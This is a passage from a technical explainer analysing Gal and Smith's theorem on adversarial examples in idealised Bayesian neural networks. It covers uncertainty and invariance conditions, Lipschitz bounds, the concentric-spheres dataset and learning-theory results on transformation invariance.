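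If 𝒯 contains only the identity, which changes nothing, then X⁺ is just the original training set X. An idealised network is still exactly right on X, continuity still puts each training image in a ball where the model is confident, and the uncertainty condition still makes the model abstain outside the balls. Steps 1 and 2 apply unchanged, so the model still has no adversarial examples. But of the 36,000 valid pictures in the cats-and-dogs task, the model is now guaranteed to answer only the 100 training photographs (0.3%) and any others that happen to lie in a ball.

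A lookup table is the limiting case, in which the balls shrink to single points. The lemma doesn't apply to it because its output isn't continuous, but the proof doesn't need the lemma here, since the table is right at those points by construction. If the continuous toy model's output changed 1,000 times as steeply near the two training points, its balls would have a radius of 0.0001, close to this limit.

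The uncertainty condition prevents confident errors, and the invariance condition provides coverage. In their critique of the proof, Gal and Smith write that they use invariance "to guarantee good coverage", and that a model without the right invariances might reject valid inputs for no good reason. Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, similarly distinguish detecting an adversarial example from fixing it. A model that abstains has detected the problem, but ideally it would classify every valid input confidently and correctly.

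Invariance alone isn't enough either. A network can be right on every orbit of its training images and still confidently label random static. Training can't prevent this, because there are infinitely many inputs outside X⁺ and no training run can cover them all. For the same reason, Gal and Smith reject adding "don't know" as a third class with its own training examples.

Unlimited data could provide coverage in place of invariance. Carbone and colleagues study Bayesian networks with very many weights in the limit of infinite training data, where every sampled network is exactly right wherever data can occur. They don't need a set of transformations, because the data already include every valid input. They prove that at almost every such input, the gradient of the loss averages to zero over the sampled networks, provided that the prior favours none of the networks that fit the data. An attack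 that follows the average gradient then has no direction to move in. But their theorem covers only gradient-based attacks, while Gal and Smith's makes no assumption about how the attacker finds the altered image.

### No continuous model meets the stated condition

Taken literally, the uncertainty condition is impossible to satisfy. Consider a straight line from a training cat, where p = 0, to a training dog, where p = 1. Since p is continuous, it must equal ε at some point z on the line. But z can't lie inside a ball, where p is strictly below ε or strictly above 1 − ε, or outside the balls, where the condition requires p to be strictly between ε and 1 − ε. So no continuous two-class model trained on both labels can be an idealised BNN as Gal and Smith define it.

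In the toy model, z is the point 0.1, at the edge of the cat's ball. The output there is 0.1, so its entropy is exactly H(0.1), but the condition requires an entropy greater than H(0.1). This conflict is hard to see in the published proof because the last step relaxes the inequality and concludes only that ε ≤ p ≤ 1 − ε.

A small change repairs the definition. It is enough to require that the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction, be at least H(ε) outside the balls:

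$$H(p(x')) \ge H(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } x' \notin U.$$

The entropy at z equals H(ε), which the new condition allows. Step 1 now gives ε ≤ p(x′) ≤ 1 − ε. A confident prediction must be strictly above 1 − ε or strictly below ε, so x′ still can't be an adversarial example. Step 2 does not change.

Replacing ">" with "≥" while keeping mutual information would not work as well. The predictive entropy at z is exactly H(ε), so the mutual information can reach H(ε) only if the average entropy of the individual networks' outputs, which is subtracted from it, is zero. Every sampled network, apart from a set with probability zero, would then have to output exactly 0 or exactly 1 at z. With ε = 0.1, the condition would hold if nine tenths of the networks output 0 and one tenth output 1. It would fail for networks with a logistic output, because their outputs are always strictly between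 0 and 1.

After the repair, the theorem no longer depends on epistemic uncertainty, because predictive entropy doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) points out. Bayesian averaging is one way to meet the repaired condition, but a single, non-Bayesian network also meets it if it outputs 0.5 everywhere outside the balls. This fits Gal and Smith's remark that the proof extends to other models, such as a radial basis function network whose prediction returns to 0.5 quickly enough as the input moves away from the data.

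### How large are the balls?

The lemma shows that every δₓ is positive but doesn't give its size. If pixel values are bounded, a standard result about continuous functions provides one radius that works for all of X⁺, but it could be a billionth of a pixel's range. So the theorem doesn't certify robustness at any stated perturbation radius. By contrast, the designer chooses the distance in a nearest-neighbour rule with a cut-off τ, such as the one in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020).

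A Lipschitz constant L for p itself would supply the missing number:

$$|p(x) - p(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

At a dog in the training set, p is 1, and the model remains confident until p has fallen by ε. The input must move at least ε/L for p to fall that far, so every ball can have radius ε/L. With ε = 0.1, the radius is 0.1 for L = 1 and 0.01 for L = 10. If a network outputs 0.98 on the dog, p has to fall by only 0.08 to reach 0.9, so the radius is 0.08/L.

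The same inequality completes step 2. Changing a confident "cat" into a confident "dog" requires p to rise from below ε to above 1 − ε, so the input has to change by more than (1 − 2ε)/L. The confident regions are 0.8 apart in the toy model, where L is 1, and 0.008 apart in its steep variant, where L is 100.

A model with a small L can still fit its training data. According to *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c can label every training point correctly under all perturbations smaller than c/2, where c is the separation between the two classes. Rescaling that function's scores from the range −1 to 1 to probabilities between 0 and 1 halves its constant to 1/c, so ε/L is εc. If cats and dogs are at least 6 units apart and ε is 0.1, each training image can have a confident ball of radius 0.6.

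Finding a useful L for a trained network is harder. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid but usually very pessimistic bound. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the score. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so the bound for p is 256, and ε/L is only about 0.0004. Building the network from layers with a constant of 1 instead keeps the product at 1.

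Even the exact global constant may be a poor guide to the size of the balls. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) notes that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions determine the global constant. In the steep variant of the toy model, which behaves this way, the balls have a radius of 0.496, but ε/L guarantees only 0.001. A local constant, which bounds the slope only near the input in question, certifies nearly the whole ball around the cat, because the output is completely flat within 0.495 of the cat.

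*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lipschitz constant L to decide when a model should abstain. In the two-class case, an attack of size r can change p by at most Lr. If the attack changes the predicted label, p moves from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it ends within Lr of 0.5. A model that abstains whenever p is in that range therefore catches every such attack. With L = 1 and r = 0.2, it abstains when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. With L = 10 and the same r, it always abstains, and its guarantee is as useless as that of the degenerate models.

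Their experiments show how much this can reduce coverage. For a standard pretrained network on CIFAR-10, they replaced the unknown global constant with local estimates. Their detectors rejected every successful attack tried within the radius, and 62–82% of these rejections had a proof. But in one test at a straight-line radius of 0.5, a detector also rejected 93.6% of the unaltered images. Adversarially training the underlying network lowered this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

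Gal and Smith suspected a connection between a BNN's Lipschitz constant and its uncertainty. p must change slowly enough to leave balls of a useful size but quickly enough to become uncertain outside them. A Lipschitz constant only limits how quickly p can change, so it allows a constant function, which has L = 0 and never becomes less confident. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) derives a measure of uncertainty from a Lipschitz constant by considering every function that has this constant and is consistent with the data. These functions can differ more as the input moves away from the nearest training point, so the worst-case error bound grows with that distance. However, the bound is computed alongside the network's prediction and doesn't make the prediction itself less confident.

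### Does any network meet the conditions?

Gal and Smith prove only that a network meeting their definition of an idealised BNN would have no adversarial examples. They stress that they have not proved such a network exists. They add that the definition can't hold for every architecture, because some become uncertain too slowly or not at all.

The toy model meets the repaired definition, and the same construction works in any number of dimensions if the cats and dogs in X⁺ are some minimum distance apart. In this construction, p rises from 0 with the distance to the nearest cat, or falls from 1 with the distance to the nearest dog, until it reaches 0.5. The result is a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier, and computing it requires finding the nearest point among all the transformed training images. But its existence doesn't show that the usual training of a neural network produces anything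 similar.

For ReLU networks, which are the most common kind, the theory gives a reason for doubt. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network's scores follow straight lines once the input is far enough from the origin. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, start from an earlier theorem that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes an ordinary ReLU network as confident as one likes. They then put a Gaussian distribution on the weights of the last layer and prove, using a standard approximation for the average prediction, that the confidence far from the data can't exceed

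$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, μ is the vector of average weights, and λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

This limit is below 1, but the theorem requires it to be at most 1 − ε, which is 0.9 when ε = 0.1. If the length of μ is 3, the limit is 0.992 when λ_min is 1, which still allows confident answers, and 0.895 when λ_min is 5, which is just low enough. But the variance can't be set freely. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that a wider prior also lowers confidence on the training data and nearby test data, where an idealised network has to be certain.

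*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) traces the remaining overconfidence to how the variance grows. Far from the data, the average score grows in proportion to the distance and its variance in proportion to the square of the distance. The confidence depends roughly on the score divided by the square root of the variance, which approaches a constant. The paper therefore adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. If the average score at distance α is 3α and its variance is α², the confidence approaches 0.992 as α grows. With an additional variance of α³, the confidence is 0.81 at α = 10 and 0.62 at α = 100, and it approaches 0.5.

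The added process is designed to have almost no effect near the data, so that it doesn't disturb the network's ordinary predictions. Gal and Smith's condition applies from the edge of the balls outwards, and an attacked image usually lies close to a real one. A guarantee about very distant inputs helps against some garbage images, but it doesn't show whether the network becomes uncertain close enough to the data to stop a small perturbation.

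## How can a symmetry turn two training examples into full coverage?

Coverage is hard to calculate for photographs, because nobody can list every transformation that preserves a photograph's label. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset for which it can be calculated. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Points at distance 1 from the origin belong to one class and points at distance 1.3 to the other, so the classes form two spheres with the same centre. Both classes are equally common, and the points of each are spread evenly over its sphere. Rotating a point about the origin doesn't change its distance from the origin (its radius), so its label stays the same.

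### Errors on the spheres themselves

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. They put the error rate below 1 in 10 million, although the test doesn't quite establish this. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10 million, 20 million tests would show no errors about 14% of the time.

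The manifold attack nevertheless found errors. Each step moves the point in the direction that raises the loss, then rescales it to its original radius. The point therefore stays on its own sphere and keeps its true label, so any mistake is a mistake on a valid input. With steps of size 0.01, attacks that started from random points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The nearest errors may be even closer, since the attack does not always find them.

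The network also confidently assigned some points with a radius above 2 to the inner sphere, so it had garbage examples too. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

A simpler model shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. The quadratic network computes the score

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1,$$

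where z is a rotated copy of the input and training sets both the rotation and the numbers αᵢ. A negative score means "inner sphere". The network is right on every point of both spheres exactly when each αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

After training on 1 million points, the network made no errors in 20 million tests, yet most of its αᵢ were outside this range. The paper reports 325 wrong values and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in its text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. At a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the αᵢ, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards a direction with a high αᵢ. If one αᵢ is 1.2, the network gives the inner point that lies entirely along that direction a score of 0.2 and misclassifies it.

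With 50 million training points, all 500 values ended up in the right range, and the network made no errors anywhere on the spheres. But ordinary training does not reliably preserve such a solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network from a perfect setting, training lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss, and the attack found errors after 1,000 steps.

### How little 50 million points cover

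One cautious model is confident only within 0.3 of a training point. A larger distance would cause conflicts because the spheres are 0.3 apart, so some inputs could be within that distance of training points from both classes.

On the inner sphere, the inputs within 0.3 of a training point form a round cap. Its angle, measured from the origin, is θ = 2·arcsin(0.15), or about 0.301 radians. *Sharp Limits of Graph-Based Nearest Neighbor Search on the Sphere* (2026) gives a formula for the cap's share of the surface in n dimensions, which is very accurate when n is large:

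$$\text{share} \approx \frac{(\sin\theta)^{n-1}}{\sqrt{2\pi(n-1)}\,\cos\theta}$$

With n = 500, this is 0.2966⁴⁹⁹ divided by about 53, or roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁶⁶. About 25 million of the training points lie on the inner sphere. Even if their caps never overlap, the caps cover only 2 × 10⁻²⁵⁸ of it. Covering the whole sphere would take more than 10²⁶⁵ points.

The share is so small because almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere are at nearly a right angle to any given point, so two random points on the inner sphere are about √2, or 1.41, apart.

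Dropping the cut-off and always using the nearest training point's label still fails on the outer sphere, as Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*. A random outer point is about 1.84 from other outer points but only 1.64 from inner ones. More data barely helps. By the cap formula, with 25 million training points on each sphere, the nearest inner point is about 1.44 away and the nearest outer point about 1.61, so the rule still labels nearly every outer point "inner".

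Garg and colleagues instead use these distances to link any two points less than about 1.49 apart. Inner points are then nearly all linked to one another, while outer points have almost no links, so a new point's links show which sphere it is on. Moving the point by up to 0.0375 rarely changes its links. They prove that a classifier based on these links can be nearly perfect with a modest training set, and that the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the dimension. The method works without built-in rotation invariance because, in high dimensions, the distance from a new point to most training points depends almost entirely on the new point's radius.

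### One training point per sphere

For any two points on a sphere, some rotation takes one to the other. The orbit of one training point is therefore its whole sphere, so one example from each class is enough for the enlarged training set X⁺ in Gal and Smith's proof to contain both spheres. Gal and Smith use this case to explain why a rotation-invariant model needs only two training points.

If the quadratic network's score must be the same for every rotation of an input, all 500 αᵢ must equal a single number α. The inner example requires α < 1, and the outer example requires 1.69α > 1. Any α that meets both conditions classifies every point on both spheres correctly. Without invariance, training has to get 500 numbers right, and a test on random points shows few errors even when most of those numbers are wrong.

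A Gaussian process can have the same symmetry and also become uncertain away from the spheres. Bardou, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Bayesian Optimization via Max Kernels*, derive a suitable kernel for rotations in the plane, and the same formula works in 500 dimensions:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(\lVert x\rVert - \lVert x'\rVert)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here ‖x‖ is the radius of x. The kernel treats two points with the same radius as identical, even if they lie on opposite sides of the sphere.

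Take a length scale ℓ of 0.1 and one noise-free training point on each sphere. The kernel's value between the two training points is exp(−4.5), or 0.011. Halfway between the spheres, at radius 1.15, its value to each training point is exp(−1.125), or 0.325. The variance there is

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 0.325^2}{1 + 0.011} \approx 0.79.$$

To turn this process into a classifier, we label the inner sphere 0 and the outer sphere 1, and set the average prediction before training to 0.5. We treat the average prediction after training as the probability p that a point is on the outer sphere, clipping values that fall slightly below 0 or above 1.

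| Radius of the input | Variance | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 1 (inner sphere) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 (outer sphere) | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a confidence threshold of ε = 0.1, the model confidently answers "inner" at radii from about 0.93 to 1.06 and "outer" from about 1.24 to 1.37. These ranges include both spheres, so the model has full coverage, and it abstains everywhere else, including on garbage far from the spheres. Moving an input by some distance changes its radius by at most that distance, so an attacker needs a change of at least 0.18 to turn any confident answer into the other one, and at least 0.24 when starting from a valid input. These numbers follow from the kernel in this example, and Gal and Smith's theorem does not provide them.

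The ordinary kernel with the same length scale uses the distance between two points instead of the difference in their radii. At a distance of 1.41, its value is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a training point has practically no influence on a typical new point on its own sphere.

The ordinary kernel stays the same when both points are rotated together, because the distance between them doesn't change. *Learning with Algebraic Invariances, and the Invariant Kernel Trick* (2014) calls this diagonal invariance and notes that it is weaker than full invariance, where each point can be transformed separately without changing the kernel. Only full invariance lets one training point represent its entire orbit.

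Averaging the ordinary kernel over all rotations also gives a fully invariant kernel. One training point again reduces the variance to zero on the whole sphere, but the averaging can distort the uncertainty elsewhere. By Bardou and colleagues' formula for the plane, with ℓ = 0.5, the variance before training is 1 at the origin, 0.21 at radius 1 and 0.10 at radius 2. Training can only reduce the variance, so this model's uncertainty would be lower farther out.

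### What invariance and uncertainty each contribute

In an appendix, Gal and Smith compare several idealised models on the spheres by reasoning about what each could do, without running experiments. In the table, RBF stands for radial basis function.

| Model | Confident errors on the spheres | Confident labels far from them | Coverage of the spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | Possible | Possible | High |
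| Ordinary network with rotation invariance | None | Possible | Full |
| BNN | None | None | Low |
| BNN with rotation invariance | None | None | Full |
| RBF network | None | None | Low |
| RBF network with rotation invariance | None | None | Full |
| Nearest neighbour with cut-off, input space | None | None | Low |
| Nearest neighbour with cut-off, rotation-invariant features | None | None | Full |

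Rotation invariance does not make an ordinary network abstain on inputs away from the spheres. In the quadratic network with every αᵢ equal to 0.8, an input of radius 5 has a score of 0.8 × 25 − 1 = 19, so the network would confidently label it "outer". Gal and Smith note that a "don't know" class would not help even with rotation invariance, because training would still have to cover infinitely many radii other than 1 and 1.3.

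A nearest-neighbour model can use the radius itself as its feature. With a cut-off of 0.1, the model accepts radii from 0.9 to 1.1 and from 1.2 to 1.4, so an attacker must change the radius by at least 0.1 to swap one confident label for the other. Other features may be less safe, because if a feature extractor gives random static the same features as a training example, the cut-off won't reject the static. Gal and Smith also warn that a single cut-off may be too strict in some parts of the input space and too loose in others.

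The low coverage of the BNN without invariance is a worst case. Bekasov and Murray tested Bayesian models on the same 500-dimensional spheres, using only 1,000 training points. Their model computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates and turns it into a probability with the logistic function. Their attack searched the spheres for the point with the highest predicted probability of the wrong label.

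| Method | Average probability of the correct label on new points | Highest probability of the wrong label under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One best setting of the weights | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| MCMC with a symmetry-friendly prior | 1.000 | 0.341 |

The first two methods make confident errors. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian fitted at its peak, resists the attack only because all its predictions are uncertain. MCMC without the special prior gives uncertain predictions under attack, but its average confidence on new points is 0.976, even though none of them is likely to lie near a training point.

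This is possible because the model's boundary is always an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, so 1,000 points restrict it everywhere, not just nearby. Squaring also makes the model invariant to flipping the signs of any coordinates, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, transformations. Even if these were used to copy the 25 million inner points, the cautious model with the 0.3 cut-off would cover less than 10⁻¹⁰⁷ of the inner sphere.

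The symmetry-friendly prior in the last row assumes that the weights scatter around a common average, which the data determine. Equal weights give a spherical boundary, so the prior favours rotation invariance without enforcing it. This prior restored full confidence on new points and lowered the worst error from 0.558 to 0.341. The benefit was less clear when Bekasov and Murray tested fresh samples of the weights on the points the attack had already found. The probability of the wrong label was then 0.301 with this prior and 0.205 without it.

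Nothing in either MCMC model would make it abstain far from the spheres. Along any ray from the origin, the score changes in proportion to the squared radius, so a sampled model that correctly separates radius 1 from radius 1.3 on that ray is even more confident of "outer" at radius 10.

### Test error and the distance to the nearest error

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on these spheres, any model with a small error rate has errors close to most inputs. This seems to conflict with a theorem that says a model can have no adversarial examples. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, at most one half, and let d be the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest misclassified one. The bound is approximately

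$$d \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1%, it is 2.33. In 500 dimensions, d is then at most 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which shows that errors covering a given fraction of the sphere are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But a random point's coordinate along the line through the poles is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, from zero, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of about 0.10, so its edge is close to most of the sphere.

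| Error rate μ on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.4 |
| 0 | no limit |

The ReLU network's measured distance of 0.18 fits this bound. Even doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

If μ is zero, there are no errors for a point to be near, and Gilmer and colleagues' theorem explicitly excludes this case. A rotation-invariant classifier gives the same label to the whole inner sphere, so μ can only be 0 or 1. If the classifier gets one training example on that sphere right, μ is 0. The idealised models in Gal and Smith's theorem make no errors on either sphere, so the bound does not apply to them. But the invariance must be exact, because a model that is only nearly invariant may misclassify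 a tiny part of the sphere, and then the bound applies.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) say in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that Gilmer and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. This is wrong because the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and the quadratic network trained on 50 million points made none.

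The same geometry limits models that abstain. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that if a sphere is split into a few sizeable regions, most points lie close to a different region. One of these regions can be the inputs on which a model abstains. If a model abstains on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest such input is at most about 0.10.

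Gilmer and colleagues' manifold attack on the spheres disproved the idea that adversarial examples always lie where data are rare. Gal and Smith reply that the idea holds for models that have the data's invariances and classify the training points correctly. Any adversarial examples for such models must lie off the spheres, where uncertainty can be used to detect them.

It is unclear how much of this geometry carries over to photographs. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of MNIST's handwritten digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. For a trained network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. A 1% error rate therefore doesn't by itself force errors to be as close to images as they are in trained networks.

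Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each image class occupies a rapidly shrinking share of the input space as resolution rises, which breaks the assumptions behind most proofs of this kind. Attacks still became easier by their measure, the average squared change per pixel value. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, this average, at a 90% attack success rate, fell tenfold as images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, so the straight-line distance between the original and altered images nearly doubled.

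## How much does the invariance assumption take for granted?

On the spheres, the label-preserving transformations are rotations, which are easy to write down. Gal and Smith's general definition allows any map T such that T(x) has the same true label as x for every training input x, and this includes some strange maps.

### Any cat can become any other cat

For any valid photograph c of a cat that is not in the training set, we can define a map that sends every training cat to c and leaves all other images unchanged. The map preserves the label of every training input, so it belongs to 𝒯, and c belongs to the enlarged training set X⁺. The same construction works for dogs, so if the training set contains at least one cat and one dog, X⁺ contains every valid picture of either animal.

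By definition, an idealised network classifies every valid picture (all of X⁺) correctly and with complete confidence. The theorem is therefore that a model which is always right on valid inputs and has low confidence away from them has no adversarial examples. Two training pictures are enough for full coverage only because the theorem assumes perfect accuracy.

An informal passage before the definitions suggests a smaller set, because Gal and Smith describe the transformations there as extracted from the model's own architecture. For a shift-invariant network, X⁺ would then contain the training images and shifted copies of them. This assumption is much weaker, but it no longer excludes useless models, because X⁺ is just the original training set when a network has no built-in invariances.

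### From perfect accuracy back to invariance

The implication also runs the other way. In an appendix, Gal and Smith consider a model f with zero expected error on data without ambiguous labels. Such a model gives the true label for almost every x, meaning all inputs except a set with probability zero. If T preserves the true label, then x and T(x) have the same label, and f is right on both:

$$f(T(x)) = y = f(x) \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

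So a perfectly accurate model is invariant to T almost everywhere. This argument requires several conditions that the appendix doesn't state.

- T must preserve the labels of all valid inputs. The definition of 𝒯 checks only the training inputs, so it also admits maps that turn an unseen cat into a dog.
- T(x) must itself be a valid input. If upside-down photographs never occur in the data, a model can have zero expected error and still get all of them wrong.
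- "Almost every" must refer to the data distribution and not to volume. The two spheres have zero volume in 500-dimensional space, so a model could be wrong on both of them and still be right on almost all of the space by volume.
- T must not send many inputs to the few on which f is wrong. Rotations of the spheres are safe because they preserve probabilities. The map that sends every cat to c is not. A single photograph can have probability zero, so f may mislabel c at no cost, and then f(T(x)) differs from f(x) for every cat that f gets right.

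Even for rotations, a function that is invariant at "almost every" point need not be constant on each orbit. Suppose f is wrong at a single point of the inner sphere. Each rotation changes its answer at no more than two points, the wrong point itself and the point that the rotation moves there. But every point of the sphere can be rotated to the wrong one, so the sphere is a single orbit, and f is not constant on it.

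If p is continuous and equals 0 at almost every point of the inner sphere, it equals 0 at every point. If p were positive at some point, it would also be positive on a patch around that point, and that patch would have positive probability. The same reasoning applies to the photograph c, provided that every neighbourhood of c has positive probability.

For the continuous models in the theorem, invariance to every label-preserving map amounts to perfect accuracy on valid inputs. The assumption is distinct from accuracy only if it is limited to a specified, structured set of transformations, such as rotations or shifts of up to five pixels. Developers can build invariance to such a set into a network, and they can test it without labels by comparing f(x) with f(T(x)) for transformations T in the set.

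The spheres are a special case because rotations connect all the inputs of a class, whereas a named set of transformations usually connects far fewer. Shifts, rotations and changes of brightness can't turn one cat into every other cat, so photographs fall into a vast number of orbits. The invariance assumption doesn't provide a way to generalise from one orbit to another, so a network must do that by some other means.

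### Can anyone check the condition?

Carbone and colleagues objected that nobody can check a network against all the symmetries of its data. Gal and Smith had conceded much of this two years earlier, when they wrote that it is very difficult to say which transformations leave a real data distribution unchanged. They proposed measuring coverage instead. Their evidence was a test accuracy above 99% on MNIST, from a network that used dropout, which switches off random units at each prediction and so approximates a Bayesian neural network. They argue in the appendix that a very low error rate suggests the network has picked up the invariances that matter.

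This reply is good enough to exclude the lookup table. A stricter test would count only confident answers, since accuracy also gives credit for a correct label with a probability of 0.6. Gal and Smith add that convolutional networks usually have low uncertainty on test images from the same source as their training data.

Test accuracy doesn't verify the theorem's invariance assumption. Suppose a model has error rate μ, and T preserves both the data distribution and each input's correct answer. The model can answer differently on x and T(x) only if it is wrong on at least one of them, so this happens with probability at most 2μ. With 1% error, a transformation chosen in advance changes the answer on at most 2% of inputs. But an attacker can choose a different transformation for each input, and the bound doesn't cover that case.

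The difference is large on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network made no errors on random points, so a rotation picked beforehand changes the network's label for almost no point. Yet their manifold attack, which in effect searches for a harmful rotation, found errors by turning points only about 10 degrees on average. A test set measures coverage on ordinary inputs, not on the inputs an attacker would choose.

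The digits in MNIST are also centred, so a score of 99% provides no evidence about how a model would classify a digit moved to the corner of the image.

When the group is specified, statistical tests can answer part of the objection. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) describes tests of whether a data distribution is invariant under a given compact group (these include all finite groups and the rotations). *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) explains the basic method, which is to compute a statistic from the sample, then repeatedly apply random members of the group to the data and recompute the statistic. If the distribution is invariant, the original value should look like any of the others.

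The labels can be invariant under a transformation even when the distribution of inputs is not, though. Most photographs of cats are upright, so their distribution fails a test for rotation invariance, even though a rotated cat is still a cat. Passing a test also doesn't prove invariance, since a small sample may not reveal a small asymmetry.

Someone still has to propose the group of transformations. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) call identifying a task's invariances a challenging problem in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, and they rely partly on expert knowledge. Their example is the octagonal shape of an American stop sign. Stickers can make a camera-based classifier misclassify the sign as a speed limit sign, but a laser scan still shows an octagon, so their system considers only labels with that shape.

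### What a learner gains from a known set

Learning theory gives the number of examples a learner needs once the transformations are known. That number depends on the VC dimension of H, the set of classifiers the learner chooses from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way, and a larger one generally means that the learner needs more examples.

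Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, prove a theorem for any known set 𝒯, whether or not it is a group. Let D be the distribution of labelled inputs, and let the error of a classifier h under T be

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[h(T(x)) \neq y\right].$$

The learner computes each classifier's training error under every T and picks the classifier ĥ whose worst error is lowest. Write H∘𝒯 for the set of all functions that first apply some T in 𝒯 and then some h in H. For any η and β between 0 and ½, and any D, a training set of size

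$$m = O\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H \circ \mathcal{T}) + \log(1/\beta)}{\eta^2}\right)$$

is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − β, that

$$\sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \mathrm{err}_T(\hat h) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in H}\, \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \mathrm{err}_T(h) + \eta.$$

The classifier ĥ does almost as well under its worst transformation as the best classifier in H does under its own. This is because, with this many examples, every classifier's training error under every T is within η/2 of its true error. The worst training error of ĥ is no higher than the best classifier's, so its worst true error can be higher by at most η/2 + η/2 = η.

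A large 𝒯 need not make VC(H∘𝒯) much larger than VC(H). If 𝒯 is finite, VC(H∘𝒯) is at most of the order of VC(H) + log|𝒯|, and for 360 rotations the base-2 logarithm is only about 8.5. Linear transformations, which include rotations and shifts of an image, don't increase the VC dimension at all if the classifier's first layer can be any matrix, because a linear map followed by a matrix is another matrix. But Montasser and colleagues also construct cases where VC(H) is 1 and VC(H∘𝒯) is arbitrarily large. Any learner that must pick its answer from H then needs a number of examples that grows with VC(H∘𝒯).

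The theorem covers a weaker attacker than the manifold attack does, one who must use the same T for every test input, like someone who prints a single sticker to put on every sign. On the spheres, a rotation doesn't change the data distribution, so the error under every rotation equals the ordinary error. The ReLU network therefore does extremely well by this measure, although the manifold attack defeats it.

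If a model h is exactly invariant, meaning h(T(x)) = h(x) for every input x and every transformation T in 𝒯, an attacker gains nothing by seeing the input before picking T, and the error under attack by 𝒯 equals the ordinary error. Test accuracy then measures performance under attack, as long as the attacker only uses transformations in 𝒯.

### How much data symmetry saves

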